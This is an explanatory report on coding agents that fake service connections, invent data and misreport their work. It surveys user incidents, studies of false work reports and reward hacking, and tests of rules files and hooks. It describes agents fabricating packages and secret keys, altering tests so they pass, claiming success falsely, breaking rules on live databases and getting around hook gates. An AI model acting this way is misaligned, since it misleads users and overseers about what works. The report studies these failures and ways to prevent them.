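| Lemkin's invented people | Public complaints from before the deletion | No code, and Replit confirmed only the deletion |
| Tax-form calculator | The agent's apology | No prompts or code |
| Almost a week of mock data | A second AI's reading of the script | A saving fault could explain it |
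| Taylor's seventh SQL file | Tool-call log, not reproduced in his post | Nobody else has checked the log |
| Three days of sample data | None | Second-hand, with no named service |
| Gemini's altered domain list | None | No quoted message from the agent |
| `echo` in place of `curl` | None | The user may have misread a label |
| Great Lakes surveys | The agent's itemised list | The agent wrote the list |

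The best evidence that agents ever produce fake connections comes from people who were not complaining about an agent. DAPLab's researchers found a fake connection in an app they had built for their own study, and Catasta, speaking for Replit, described others. Neither source confirms any particular user's report, but together they make the ordinary reports believable.

Accusations that an agent did nothing are especially easy to get wrong. Tang and colleagues had a language model search session logs for moments when a developer objected to an agent's work, then ran a second check on whether the quoted evidence supported each finding. The second check rejected 13,778 of 29,896 findings, or 46%. The most common reason, given for over a third of the rejections, was that the agent might have done the supposedly missing work outside the chat log. A language model made these mistakes, but a user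 also sees only part of an agent's work in a chat window.

### What do the accounts leave out?

The number of complaints can't be turned into a rate. Fakes look rarer than they are because developers can't report the ones they haven't noticed, but they also look more common than they are because few people post about a connection that works. Nobody knows the size of either effect.

One incident that Al Hasan and Biswas collected suggests how long a hidden fault can last. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small development dataset, and the agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without warning the developer. The developer found out six months later, from a bill for $2,400 where about $30 would have been reasonable. The database was real, so this isn't a case of a fake connection. But the developer had no reason to check until the bill arrived,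 and a page showing sample data might never produce a bill.

The accounts also overrepresent the cases that wasted the most time. People who post about fakes describe losing a whole session or most of a week, but typical false reports take much less time to sort out. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, a study of ordinary sessions, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) followed 286 cases in which a user challenged a false or unsupported claim. Dealing with the claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes, with a median of 5.57 minutes. The slowest tenth of cases took more than half an hour.

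Those times cover only the agent's responses and the commands it ran. They exclude the gaps before the user's next message, when the user may have been reading code or testing the program, so users lost more time than these figures include. Yang and colleagues also classed 40% of the messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions.

### Why is an agent's confession weak evidence?

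An agent writes a confession after somebody has accused it, and the accusation is part of the text from which the model generates its reply. If that text still includes the code and the log, the model may describe correctly what it did. But it usually has no record of its reasoning at the time, and without one it can only come up with a plausible motive, much as it would for somebody else's code.

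The Replit agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked" when it deleted his database. A log could confirm the deletion but not the panic. The agent was wrong about other things in the same episode, including whether he could recover the data.

The "panicked" message concerned only the deletion, though people often quote it as if it also explained the invented people. When Lemkin complained about fake data two days earlier, the agent called itself "lazy and deceptive", which judged its character but didn't identify which records were false or where they were.

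In the tax-form case, the user separately reported the hardcoded numbers and the missing calculator. The agent's apology is the only source for what the calculator was meant to do and what the numbers replaced. If the apology is wrong about what the numbers replaced, the case may not involve a fake database connection.

The Gemini agent's estimate that about 95% of its reported processing was simulated looks more like a measurement. But the agent didn't explain what it had counted, and its own list supports very different figures:

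- By task, eight of the nine items were fake, or 89%. The ninth, the inventory, had a real file count but an invented speed.
- By number of files, the inventory covered about 562,000 images, while the fake runs with a stated size covered about 16,000 items. Less than 3% of that total was simulated.

Neither method gives 95%. The agent may have left out the inventory because the inventory wasn't really processing, or it may have picked a number to sound contrite. The list is more useful than the percentage because the user can open each program on it.

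Admissions about one specific claim seem to hold up better. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had admitted were false or unsupported, and compared them with the session records. They could identify the problem from the records in 339 cases, and the other 56 remained unresolved. They had excluded cases with missing material, so the proportion of identifiable problems would be lower for confessions in general.

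Tang and colleagues didn't test the agents' explanations of their own behavior. They tried to assign causes, but couldn't determine the cause of about 48% of false self-reports from the conversation. Forum readers have less evidence than the researchers did, because they see a pasted apology instead of the whole session.

### Taylor's 130 GitHub issues

Taylor searched for other people with the same problems and says he found more than 130 independent GitHub issues about Claude Code and several other tools that can run Claude, including Cursor, Copilot, Cline and Zed. He doesn't explain how he searched, what he counted as a match or how he ruled out duplicates. The count covers all sixteen of his categories of false report, few of which involve a fake connection.

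If even half of the issues match, many other people have described the same problem, which makes it less likely that Taylor's own setup caused it. The count doesn't measure how often the problem occurs, because he doesn't know how many sessions went well. It also doesn't show that the behavior is specific to Claude, because he lists only tools that run Claude. Several of the other reported fakes came from Gemini and OpenAI's Codex.

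One of the issues, about agents that apologise and then fail to apply the fix, had 874 thumbs-up. Taylor calls it the most upvoted complaint about behaviour on Claude Code's tracker. A thumbs-up takes one click and may only express annoyance at the phrase "You're absolutely right!"

He also gave his evidence, about 3,400 lines in 20 documents, to ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Claude. All four concluded that nothing checks the model's claims against what happened. Their agreement adds little because, although they didn't see each other's answers, they all read the same file, which he had put together to make his case. Claude's review was more useful in one respect, because it flagged two of his citations as overstated.

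Al Hasan and Biswas searched GitHub more systematically. They took 16,586 issues from the trackers of 13 AI models and coding tools, used three language models to narrow them down to 789, and read those by hand. They confirmed 547 safety failures and removed duplicates. Two other annotators agreed almost perfectly with the first author on 69 issues before labelling the rest independently.

Among the 547 incidents, the researchers found 86 with a false claim of having done something, 53 with forged evidence and 50 with unjustified assurances. An incident can have more than one label, so between 86 and 189 incidents involved at least one of these. Taylor's count of 130 falls within that range, which makes it plausible, though the two searches didn't cover the same issues or use the same definitions. The researchers call the first category "Deception" but specify that the term describes the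 output, not the model's intent.

This study can't provide a rate either, because people file an issue when a problem seems bad enough to report. The researchers rated 326 of the 547 incidents as high or critical in severity.

### How often do agents misreport their work?

To estimate how common the behaviour is, researchers need sessions that were not chosen because something went wrong. Several studies use the dataset from Baumann and colleagues' *SWE-chat*, which contains 6,000 sessions from open-source developers and about 355,000 tool calls. It contains no company projects, and the developers agreed to publish their logs, so they are probably more enthusiastic about agents than the average developer. Most of the sessions use Claude, which wrote about 95% of the responses that Tang and colleagues annotated from the dataset.

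Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 sessions and took one work report from each where possible, which gave them 435 usable reports. One researcher checked every claim against the records, and another verified the results. In 162 reports (37.24%), the records contradicted at least one claim or did not fully support it. Of those, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

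The share of individual claims that were false or unsupported is lower, at roughly one in five. The paper doesn't state this figure, but its detector results imply about 480 of 2,356 claims.

Another analysis of the same dataset, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* by the AI research lab Transluce, reports a much smaller number, with severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Transluce defines overselling as giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports. To count as severe, a case must have serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product, or be flagrant, such as inventing a test result.

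The 37% and 1.8% figures are compatible because they measure different things. Yang and colleagues' 37% is the share of work reports with at least one false or unsupported claim, however minor, while Transluce's 1.8% is the share of sessions with a severe case. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an agent described a list as having "infinite scroll" when users had to click a "Load more" button, an error Transluce would be very unlikely to call severe.

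The unit of measurement also differs. A session can contain several work reports, and Yang and colleagues checked only one per session. If they had checked every report in those 435 sessions, the share of sessions with a false or unsupported claim would have been the same or higher, so the severity threshold must explain most of the difference. Transluce also told its AI judge to treat uncertain cases as not severe, which lowers the rate further.

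The judge's ratings call for some caution. Transluce used Claude Opus 5 to rate the sessions and GPT-5.6 Sol to challenge each severe finding. Its staff also spot-checked results and rewrote the instructions. These checks should remove many false positives, but they do less to find cases that Claude missed.

AI judges have done badly at a similar task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether five older models could tell false successes from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, because they tended to accept confident closing messages as true.

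FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, did much better. It breaks a report into claims and compares each with the log. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. The same model found 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues also made the annotations they tested FaithDetector against, so an independent test might give a lower score.

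### Complaints and failed tasks

Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. This is a share of objections, not of sessions, and it excludes every false report that the developer believed.

In the study, complaints per message fell over time, while false self-reports made up a growing share of the remaining complaints. But that increase wasn't statistically significant for either agents in code editors or agents run from the command line when the researchers looked at the two groups separately. Command-line sessions have more false self-reports and became more common towards the end of the period, which could account for much of the rise.

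Advani examined 9,876 runs of a customer-service test in which software checks whether the agent changed the booking or issued the refund. Agents failed 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those they told the customer that the job was done. That is 36% of the failures, but about 6% of all runs.

In a second benchmark, agents wrote code to operate simulated apps such as Spotify and Amazon. Advani looked only at failed runs in which the agent had recorded either success or failure, and found that agents had recorded success in 75.8% of them. In many of these, the agent had read data from the apps but never made the required change. The models were older ones, including GPT-4o, and he excluded agents that always claimed success, so the figure is weak evidence about current coding agents.

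| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Sampled work reports | 37.24% with a false or unsupported claim |
| Transluce | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% with severe overselling |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes a developer objected to | 22.58% with inaccurate self-reporting |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Confirmed safety failures on GitHub | 53 of 547 with forged evidence |
| Advani | Failed customer-service runs | 36% reported as successes |

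The first three studies agree that false reports are common, but their findings are not independent. All three use SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues took their admitted claims from cases that Tang and colleagues had already labelled.

### How many of these are fake connections?

None of the five studies has a separate category for fake connections, but some of their categories come close.

Yang and colleagues sorted the 339 admitted claims into types, and 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. In 56 of these, the agent treated a partial result as proof that something worked. In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a mock client, which started in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. The user was misled by a mocked test, much as in the payment example, but the plugin itself was real.

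Al Hasan and Biswas's forged-evidence category includes fake "data fields" as well as fake logs, so it could cover the invented payment status. They labelled 13 incidents as hiding an error instead of fixing its cause, and that label fits a silent fallback better. They don't report how many incidents under either label involved an outside service.

The closest match is one of Transluce's severe cases. An agent was supposed to interview its user and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen calls returned an empty answer. The agent invented a choice each time, saved the choices as the user's decisions and presented a summary of them. The user then asked why nobody had asked them anything. This is very close to an agent reporting "paid, 49.00" after a payment provider returns an empty response.

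Transluce's instructions to its judge list an invented "response body", the data a service sends back, as an example of flagrant behavior, so a fake connection that the agent announced as live would probably count as severe too. Since the 1.8% also includes many other kinds of false report, fake connections are probably rarer than that in SWE-chat sessions, unless the judge missed a lot of them. The rate could be higher among people who build apps without reading code, because SWE-chat contains sessions from open-source developers.

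### Do models differ?

How often agents report failures as successes varies widely by model. In Advani's customer-service test, the share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with Anthropic's two models at 30–35%. The Qwen model reasoned at length before answering, but used that reasoning to justify a claim of success instead of checking whether the action had worked.

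Transluce also reports results for each model but warns against comparing them, because the models handled different, non-random sets of sessions.

Most of the user accounts that give a date are from 2025 and involve models that newer ones have since replaced. Nobody has published a test that gives old and new models the same broken connection and counts how many fake the data, so it is unknown whether this problem has become rarer.

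## Why did the agents do it, and did instructions against it help?

Users, bloggers and company staff have offered five main explanations for fake connections: the model's training, vague requests, placeholder code already in the project, faults in the software around the model, and hidden instructions from the vendor. More than one could apply to the same case. None of the reported cases includes enough of the agent's records to show which explanations are correct, so the best evidence comes from experiments on related behavior.

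### Training that rewards code that runs

Goedecke attributes silent fallbacks to reinforcement learning, though he calls this only his best guess. In this training, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. He reasons that code with a fallback succeeds more often, so models learn to write fallbacks. If the scoring program in the payment example only checked that `get_order_status` returns a status, the version that returns "paid, 49.00" after an error would always pass, while a version that stops with an error would fail whenever the provider rejected the key.

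His example suggests that the habit doesn't depend on a missing key. He was using Codex to group wiki pages by topic with the Louvain method, a clustering algorithm. He writes that an agent given a task like this usually adds a simpler method, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, in case the first one fails. Someone trying out the result may not know which method produced it.

NessimBenA, in *Mitigating Claude Code Reward Hacking issues*, attributes both mock data and hidden errors to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a check without doing the intended task.

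Neither writer had access to the training, so both inferred the explanation from the code. It also accounts for the code better than for the agents' closing messages, because a program that scores only code doesn't need to check those messages. And it fits poorly with the domain list case, where Gemini replaced working API calls, which should have scored at least as well as mock data.

### Vague requests and leftover placeholders

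Cursor's staff suggested that a model may interpret a loosely worded request as a design task or a prototype. One user's experience in the forum thread *GPT has a Pinocchio problem* supports this. GPT-5 had written a lot of mock code, and the user believed this was because it had treated the project as a demo. The problem went away after the user added a rule that the code should be robust.

In another thread, *Does anyone know how to get Cursor AI to generate quality code*, a user complained that however explicit the request was, mocks appeared as soon as the work strayed from the original prompt. Others advised supplying a detailed plan. The complaint partly supports this advice, since the mocks seem to have appeared where the prompt gave the least detail. But vague prompts can't explain why agents used mock data after users had specifically banned it.

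One of those users' experience suggests a different cause. They had used capital letters, project rules, saved memories and direct prompts to prohibit dummy code, but Cursor still wrote fake code to make tests pass. After they deleted all the existing fake code by hand, the agent stopped producing it. This fits the argument in the calculator thread that agents copy the code they find in a project. But it is one before-and-after comparison on one project, and copying can't explain the first fake in a new project.

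### Faulty software and hidden instructions

The software around the model delivers the user's rules, runs the commands and returns the results, and any of these steps can fail. A reply in *Cursor Rules not being followed* mentions known problems with rules not loading in Cursor's Background Agent and some other places, which would keep an agent from seeing a ban on faking connections. But in *Cursor ignoring .cursorrules*, Cursor checked a similar complaint and found that the model had received the rules.

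yurukusa, in *What I found reading 808 Claude Code issues*, looked for cases where the agent or tool announced success although nothing had changed or something was already broken. A commenter, whose profile reads "AI dev partner on a real team", blames most such bugs on the surrounding software. That is plausible for lost edits and empty results. It is less plausible for invented data, because the software doesn't write "paid, 49.00" into a function.

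The claim that vendors secretly tell models to produce placeholders has the least support. Nobody has published such an instruction, and Goedecke mentions the possibility only in case his own guess is wrong. BeyondIT's *The Only CLAUDE.md Post Worth Reading Before You Write Another Rule* claims instead that Anthropic adds a hidden disclaimer to users' rules files, making the rules optional. If true, this might explain why an agent didn't follow a ban on placeholders, but not what led the agent to produce one.

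### What would tell the explanations apart?

A good experiment would give an agent the shop owner's task with an invalid key, then change one thing at a time:

| Change | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Use versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning | Training |
| Replace a loose request with a detailed one | Vague requests |
| Remove existing placeholder code | Copying |
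| Run the same model in different software | Faults in the software |
| Record everything the software sends to the model | Hidden instructions |

Matter (2026) did something similar in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, using missing software packages instead of live services. A package is ready-made code that a program needs to run. Deployment agents install a project's packages and run its tests. Matter built four small projects, each of which needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get. One package was on a private server that required a login, and another was on a company's internal network. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a substitute or changed the tests, so Matter counted every pass as a fabrication.

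Matter used two existing deployment tools, Repo2Run and SetupX, with a total of four models. In the first runs, which had no rule against substitutes, the agents fabricated the package almost every time, and the tools reported success even though the real package was missing.

Matter also altered four real projects. In three, the missing part was publicly available, and SetupX recovered it correctly. The fourth is the closest the study comes to a fake connection. Matter added a webhook security check that needed a secret key the agent didn't have. The agent looked for the key, tried to guess it, and then invented one. It wrote a package that returned the invented key and changed the test to expect the matching signature.

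These results weaken several of the explanations. Matter wrote a third, very simple agent with a known prompt, and both models tested in it, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, fabricated the package in all 16 runs without countermeasures. The behavior therefore doesn't require hidden instructions in a commercial coding tool or a fault peculiar to one tool. The agents had no fake version of the package to copy. They fabricated it in all 24 runs when asked to make the tests pass and in all 24 when asked to report whether the tests passed.

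Training is the best remaining explanation, though not necessarily reinforcement learning. Models also learn from code written by people, who often use stand-ins. Matter didn't compare models from before and after reinforcement learning.

Pressure may make agents behave worse. Meiklejohn told Claude Code that a concert was already under way but his app hadn't updated its status. The agent changed the status directly in the live database, which his rules prohibited, and later gave urgency as the reason. An agent's account of its own motives may be wrong, but *Trying to Trick Claude About Urgency* also found an effect from time pressure. On one programming task, mentioning a deadline lowered the average quality score from 7.60 to 6.67 for Claude Sonnet and from 8.25 to 7.31 for Claude Opus. The samples were small, and the scores measure code quality, not faking.

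### Did the agents lie?

To lie is to say something you believe is false in order to mislead someone. The agent's message, code and tool-call log can show that a statement was false, and sometimes that the model had contrary evidence in its context, but not that the model believed the statement was false or meant to mislead.

Claude Code found the missing SQL file as soon as Taylor challenged it, so it could have found the file earlier. Taylor argues from this that the agent knew about the file "the whole time", but the agent may not have taken the file into account when it wrote "zero errors".

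Matter's logs come closer to showing an agent's reasons, because SetupX makes the agent write down a thought before each command. In some runs, the prompt included a rule against replacing a missing package and required the agent to report the failure instead. One agent quoted this rule and wrote that it should report the failure, so forgetting the rule can't explain what it did next. It reconsidered, described a substitute as "providing the missing dependency that the project requires", and built one. But Matter warns that the logs show what the agents wrote before acting, which may not be why they acted. An agent can also break the rule without lying to the user about it.

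In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents small projects and checked their work with hidden tests. With Dhuri's rules file in place, Codex reported in 11 of 36 steps that the task was complete and all tests passed, although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. These reports were misleading but partly true, because the tests Codex had written did pass. The rules file told agents to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add idempotency keys, which let a server recognize a repeated request. Codex made the keys mandatory, which the tasks hadn't asked for. Dhuri calls such reports "over-claims" and doesn't infer intent.

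Most of the reports are therefore better described as "false" or "unsupported" than as "lies". Even "false" may be too strong for the Cursor script, because there may have been a fault in saving.

### Did bans on mock data work?

Many developers use rules files to prevent false reports. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that 49.7% of the projects it examined had a rule about verifying work before declaring it done.

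Bans on mock data failed in several reported cases. The Cursor user who lost almost a week had one, and the Great Lakes user had a file that forbade all simulation. In *Cursor isn't strictly enforcing the rules*, Tony_Xiao says Cursor ignored his "No simulated data" rule, which he had set to apply at all times. A user in *Cursor Rules dont work* had the same setting and still got "fallbacks to synthetic data everywhere".

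People replying on Cursor's forum mostly recommend clearer wording. One suggests that Tony_Xiao's rule "No backup solutions allowed" may be unclear, and a model could take it for a ban on backup copies. "No simulated data" is harder to misunderstand. In *Cursor Agent not following RULES*, someone replying concedes that a model won't necessarily follow a rule it is given, and recommends short, specific rules. Goedecke passes on a tip from Reddit to repeat "DO NOT WRITE FALLBACK CODE" several times, but he doesn't say he has tried it.

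Matter used Qwen3.5 Plus in SetupX to measure the effect of a two-sentence rule. The rule prohibited the agent from writing, stubbing or mocking a missing package and required it to report that the setup was impossible.

| Location of the rule | Fabricated with the rule | Fabricated without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's prompt | 15 of 24 runs | 16 of 16 runs |
| The project's documentation | 21 of 24 runs | 24 of 24 runs |

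The rule in the prompt made a statistically significant difference, but most runs still ended in a fabrication. The documentation made a smaller difference, which could be due to chance. Many agents never opened the file, but even when Matter showed it to them at the start, 9 of 12 fabricated the package.

Taylor's rules file worked at first. Its roughly 2,000 words included instructions to verify everything and never to claim success without evidence. By about the thirtieth message of a session, Claude Code was guessing column names again. Taylor thinks 100,000 words about the task drew the model's attention away from the rules. That may be right, but rules can also fail in other ways. SetupX sent Matter's rule to the model again at every step, and the agents still broke it.

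### Telling the agent what to do instead

The "Fail Loud, Never Fake" rule, from the Reddit discussion about three days of sample data, doesn't prohibit fallbacks. *After months with Claude Code, the biggest time sink isn't bugs* gives its order of preference:

1. The program works correctly with real data.
2. It uses a fallback and makes this visible, for example with a banner saying that the data are two hours old.
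3. It fails with a clear error message.
4. It hides the failure and looks fine, which the rule forbids.

Under this rule, the shop owner's page could show an old payment status with its date, or a message that the status is unavailable. NessimBenA's stricter rules file bans mock data, dummy keys and all code that catches errors, and requires the agent to ask for any missing credentials. That would have prevented both the dummy key and the `except` block in the payment example, but it would also stop the program from handling a brief outage gracefully. Neither source reports a test of its rules.

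Matter's results suggest that telling the agent to ask or to report a failure is at least as important as the ban. In the simple agent, Matter tried several countermeasures from earlier research, including a tool for reporting that a task had a problem:

| Countermeasure | Qwen3.5-Plus fabricated | GPT-5.6 Luna fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Reporting tool only | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
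| Policy file with a ban on substitutes | 14 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| The same file plus the reporting tool | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Ban in the prompt, with an instruction to stop and explain | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| The same prompt plus the reporting tool, with a report ending the run | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

When its prompt banned fabrication and told it to stop working, Qwen mostly avoided fabricating but continued until it reached the 60-step limit. It needed the reporting tool to finish properly.

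The full set of countermeasures worked less well when Matter applied it to the existing deployment tools. In SetupX, fabrications fell from 15 of 16 runs to 7, and reached zero only after Matter changed how the agent called its tools. Repo2Run needed the same change and a new prompt, because its original prompt included a reminder at every step to make the tests pass. A shop owner who writes "never use mock data" in a rules file but keeps asking the agent to get the page working may create a similar conflict. Adding an instruction to stop and ask if the key is missing or the provider rejects it would probably help, although nobody has tested this with live services.

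### Hooks and other barriers

A hook is a script that runs automatically, so it doesn't depend on whether the model follows a rule. In two days, Taylor's hook for checking edits caught two that had changed the wrong place without any error. His rules hadn't prevented these faults, but they weren't fake connections.

Meiklejohn has the longest record of trying both methods. He wrote in *Memory Isn't Learning* (2026) that by the end of March 2026 his rules file had more than 500 lines, and he couldn't name one mistake that Claude's saved memories had prevented. By early April he had logged 64 incidents. In 19 of them, the agent had broken a rule it already had and could explain. He had also built 56 automatic safeguards, including a hook that blocks direct changes to the database. He wrote that the agent "will comply with a wall" but "walk around a sign". He reported that some kinds of incident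 had become rarer but gave no figures.

In later posts, he is less confident about the walls. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (2026) describes a gate that required a permit and proof of passing tests for every change. Agents skipped it, broke it or got around it nine times, partly because the hook that enforced it had to be installed separately on each computer. Once the gate worked, every change had the required permit and proof, but the app still went blank because no test checked that a fully loaded page appeared.

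He soon removed the gate. In *The Tribe Has to Outlive the Model* (2026), he explains that in its last hundred runs it had caught nothing that the ordinary tests would have missed. He also defends some written rules, such as a ban on database triggers (code that a database runs automatically when data change), because they refer to a specific past disaster and take almost no effort to follow. Then, over two weeks, he added 52 more safeguards. According to *Babysitting the Agent* (2026), false claims that something worked made up 11 of 22 incidents in the first week and 16 of 34 in the second. Each safeguard stopped the fault it was built for, but the agent made different mistakes.

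To catch fake connections, a hook could run the wrong-key test before accepting a completion report, with the test stored where the agent can't edit it. The hook would have the same limit as Meiklejohn's safeguards, because the test misses fallbacks triggered by other errors.

Hooks can also fail without anyone noticing. *CLAUDE.md Under Test* (yurukusa, 2026) found that a hook with a syntax error let the forbidden command through. Some hooks only add text to the prompt, so they are another kind of written rule. Spence reports in *How to make Claude Code follow hook instructions* that he had to repeat such a hook's instruction in his rules file when the hook alone stopped being enough.

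### Do rules work better than the complaints suggest?

People whose rules work have little reason to post about them, so developer reports don't settle whether rules help. *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026) classified about 1,900 failures in a team's AI conversations and found that the agent already had the relevant knowledge in roughly 91% of them. That doesn't settle it either, because if an agent loads every rule at the start of every session, all its failures will happen with the rules loaded, however many others the rules prevent.

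The strongest evidence that written rules work comes from yurukusa, who sells hooks and had advertised them with the claim that agents skip written rules. yurukusa then tested that claim in 39 trials. Without a rule, Claude Code tried the forbidden command in all 17 trials. With the rule in its file, it tried the command in none of 22 trials, even when the rule was in the middle of 128 lines. The trials used one version of Claude Code and two kinds of task, so they don't show that it would always obey written rules.

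Results from real projects are more mixed. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 2,053 instructions against the code that agents later committed. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time they applied and never followed 37.3%. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and many of the automatic checks were faulty. The study also can't show whether an agent would have done the same thing without the instruction.

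Rules can also do harm. In Dhuri's experiment, Codex passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the rules file and 67.7% with it, because of the clash over idempotency keys. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

Rules seem to help, but a ban on one command is easy to follow because the agent can usually finish the job another way. An agent that obeys a ban on mock data can't finish the job at all if the API key is missing. Matter's agents also had to choose between obeying the rule and finishing the job, and in SetupX most of them broke the rule.
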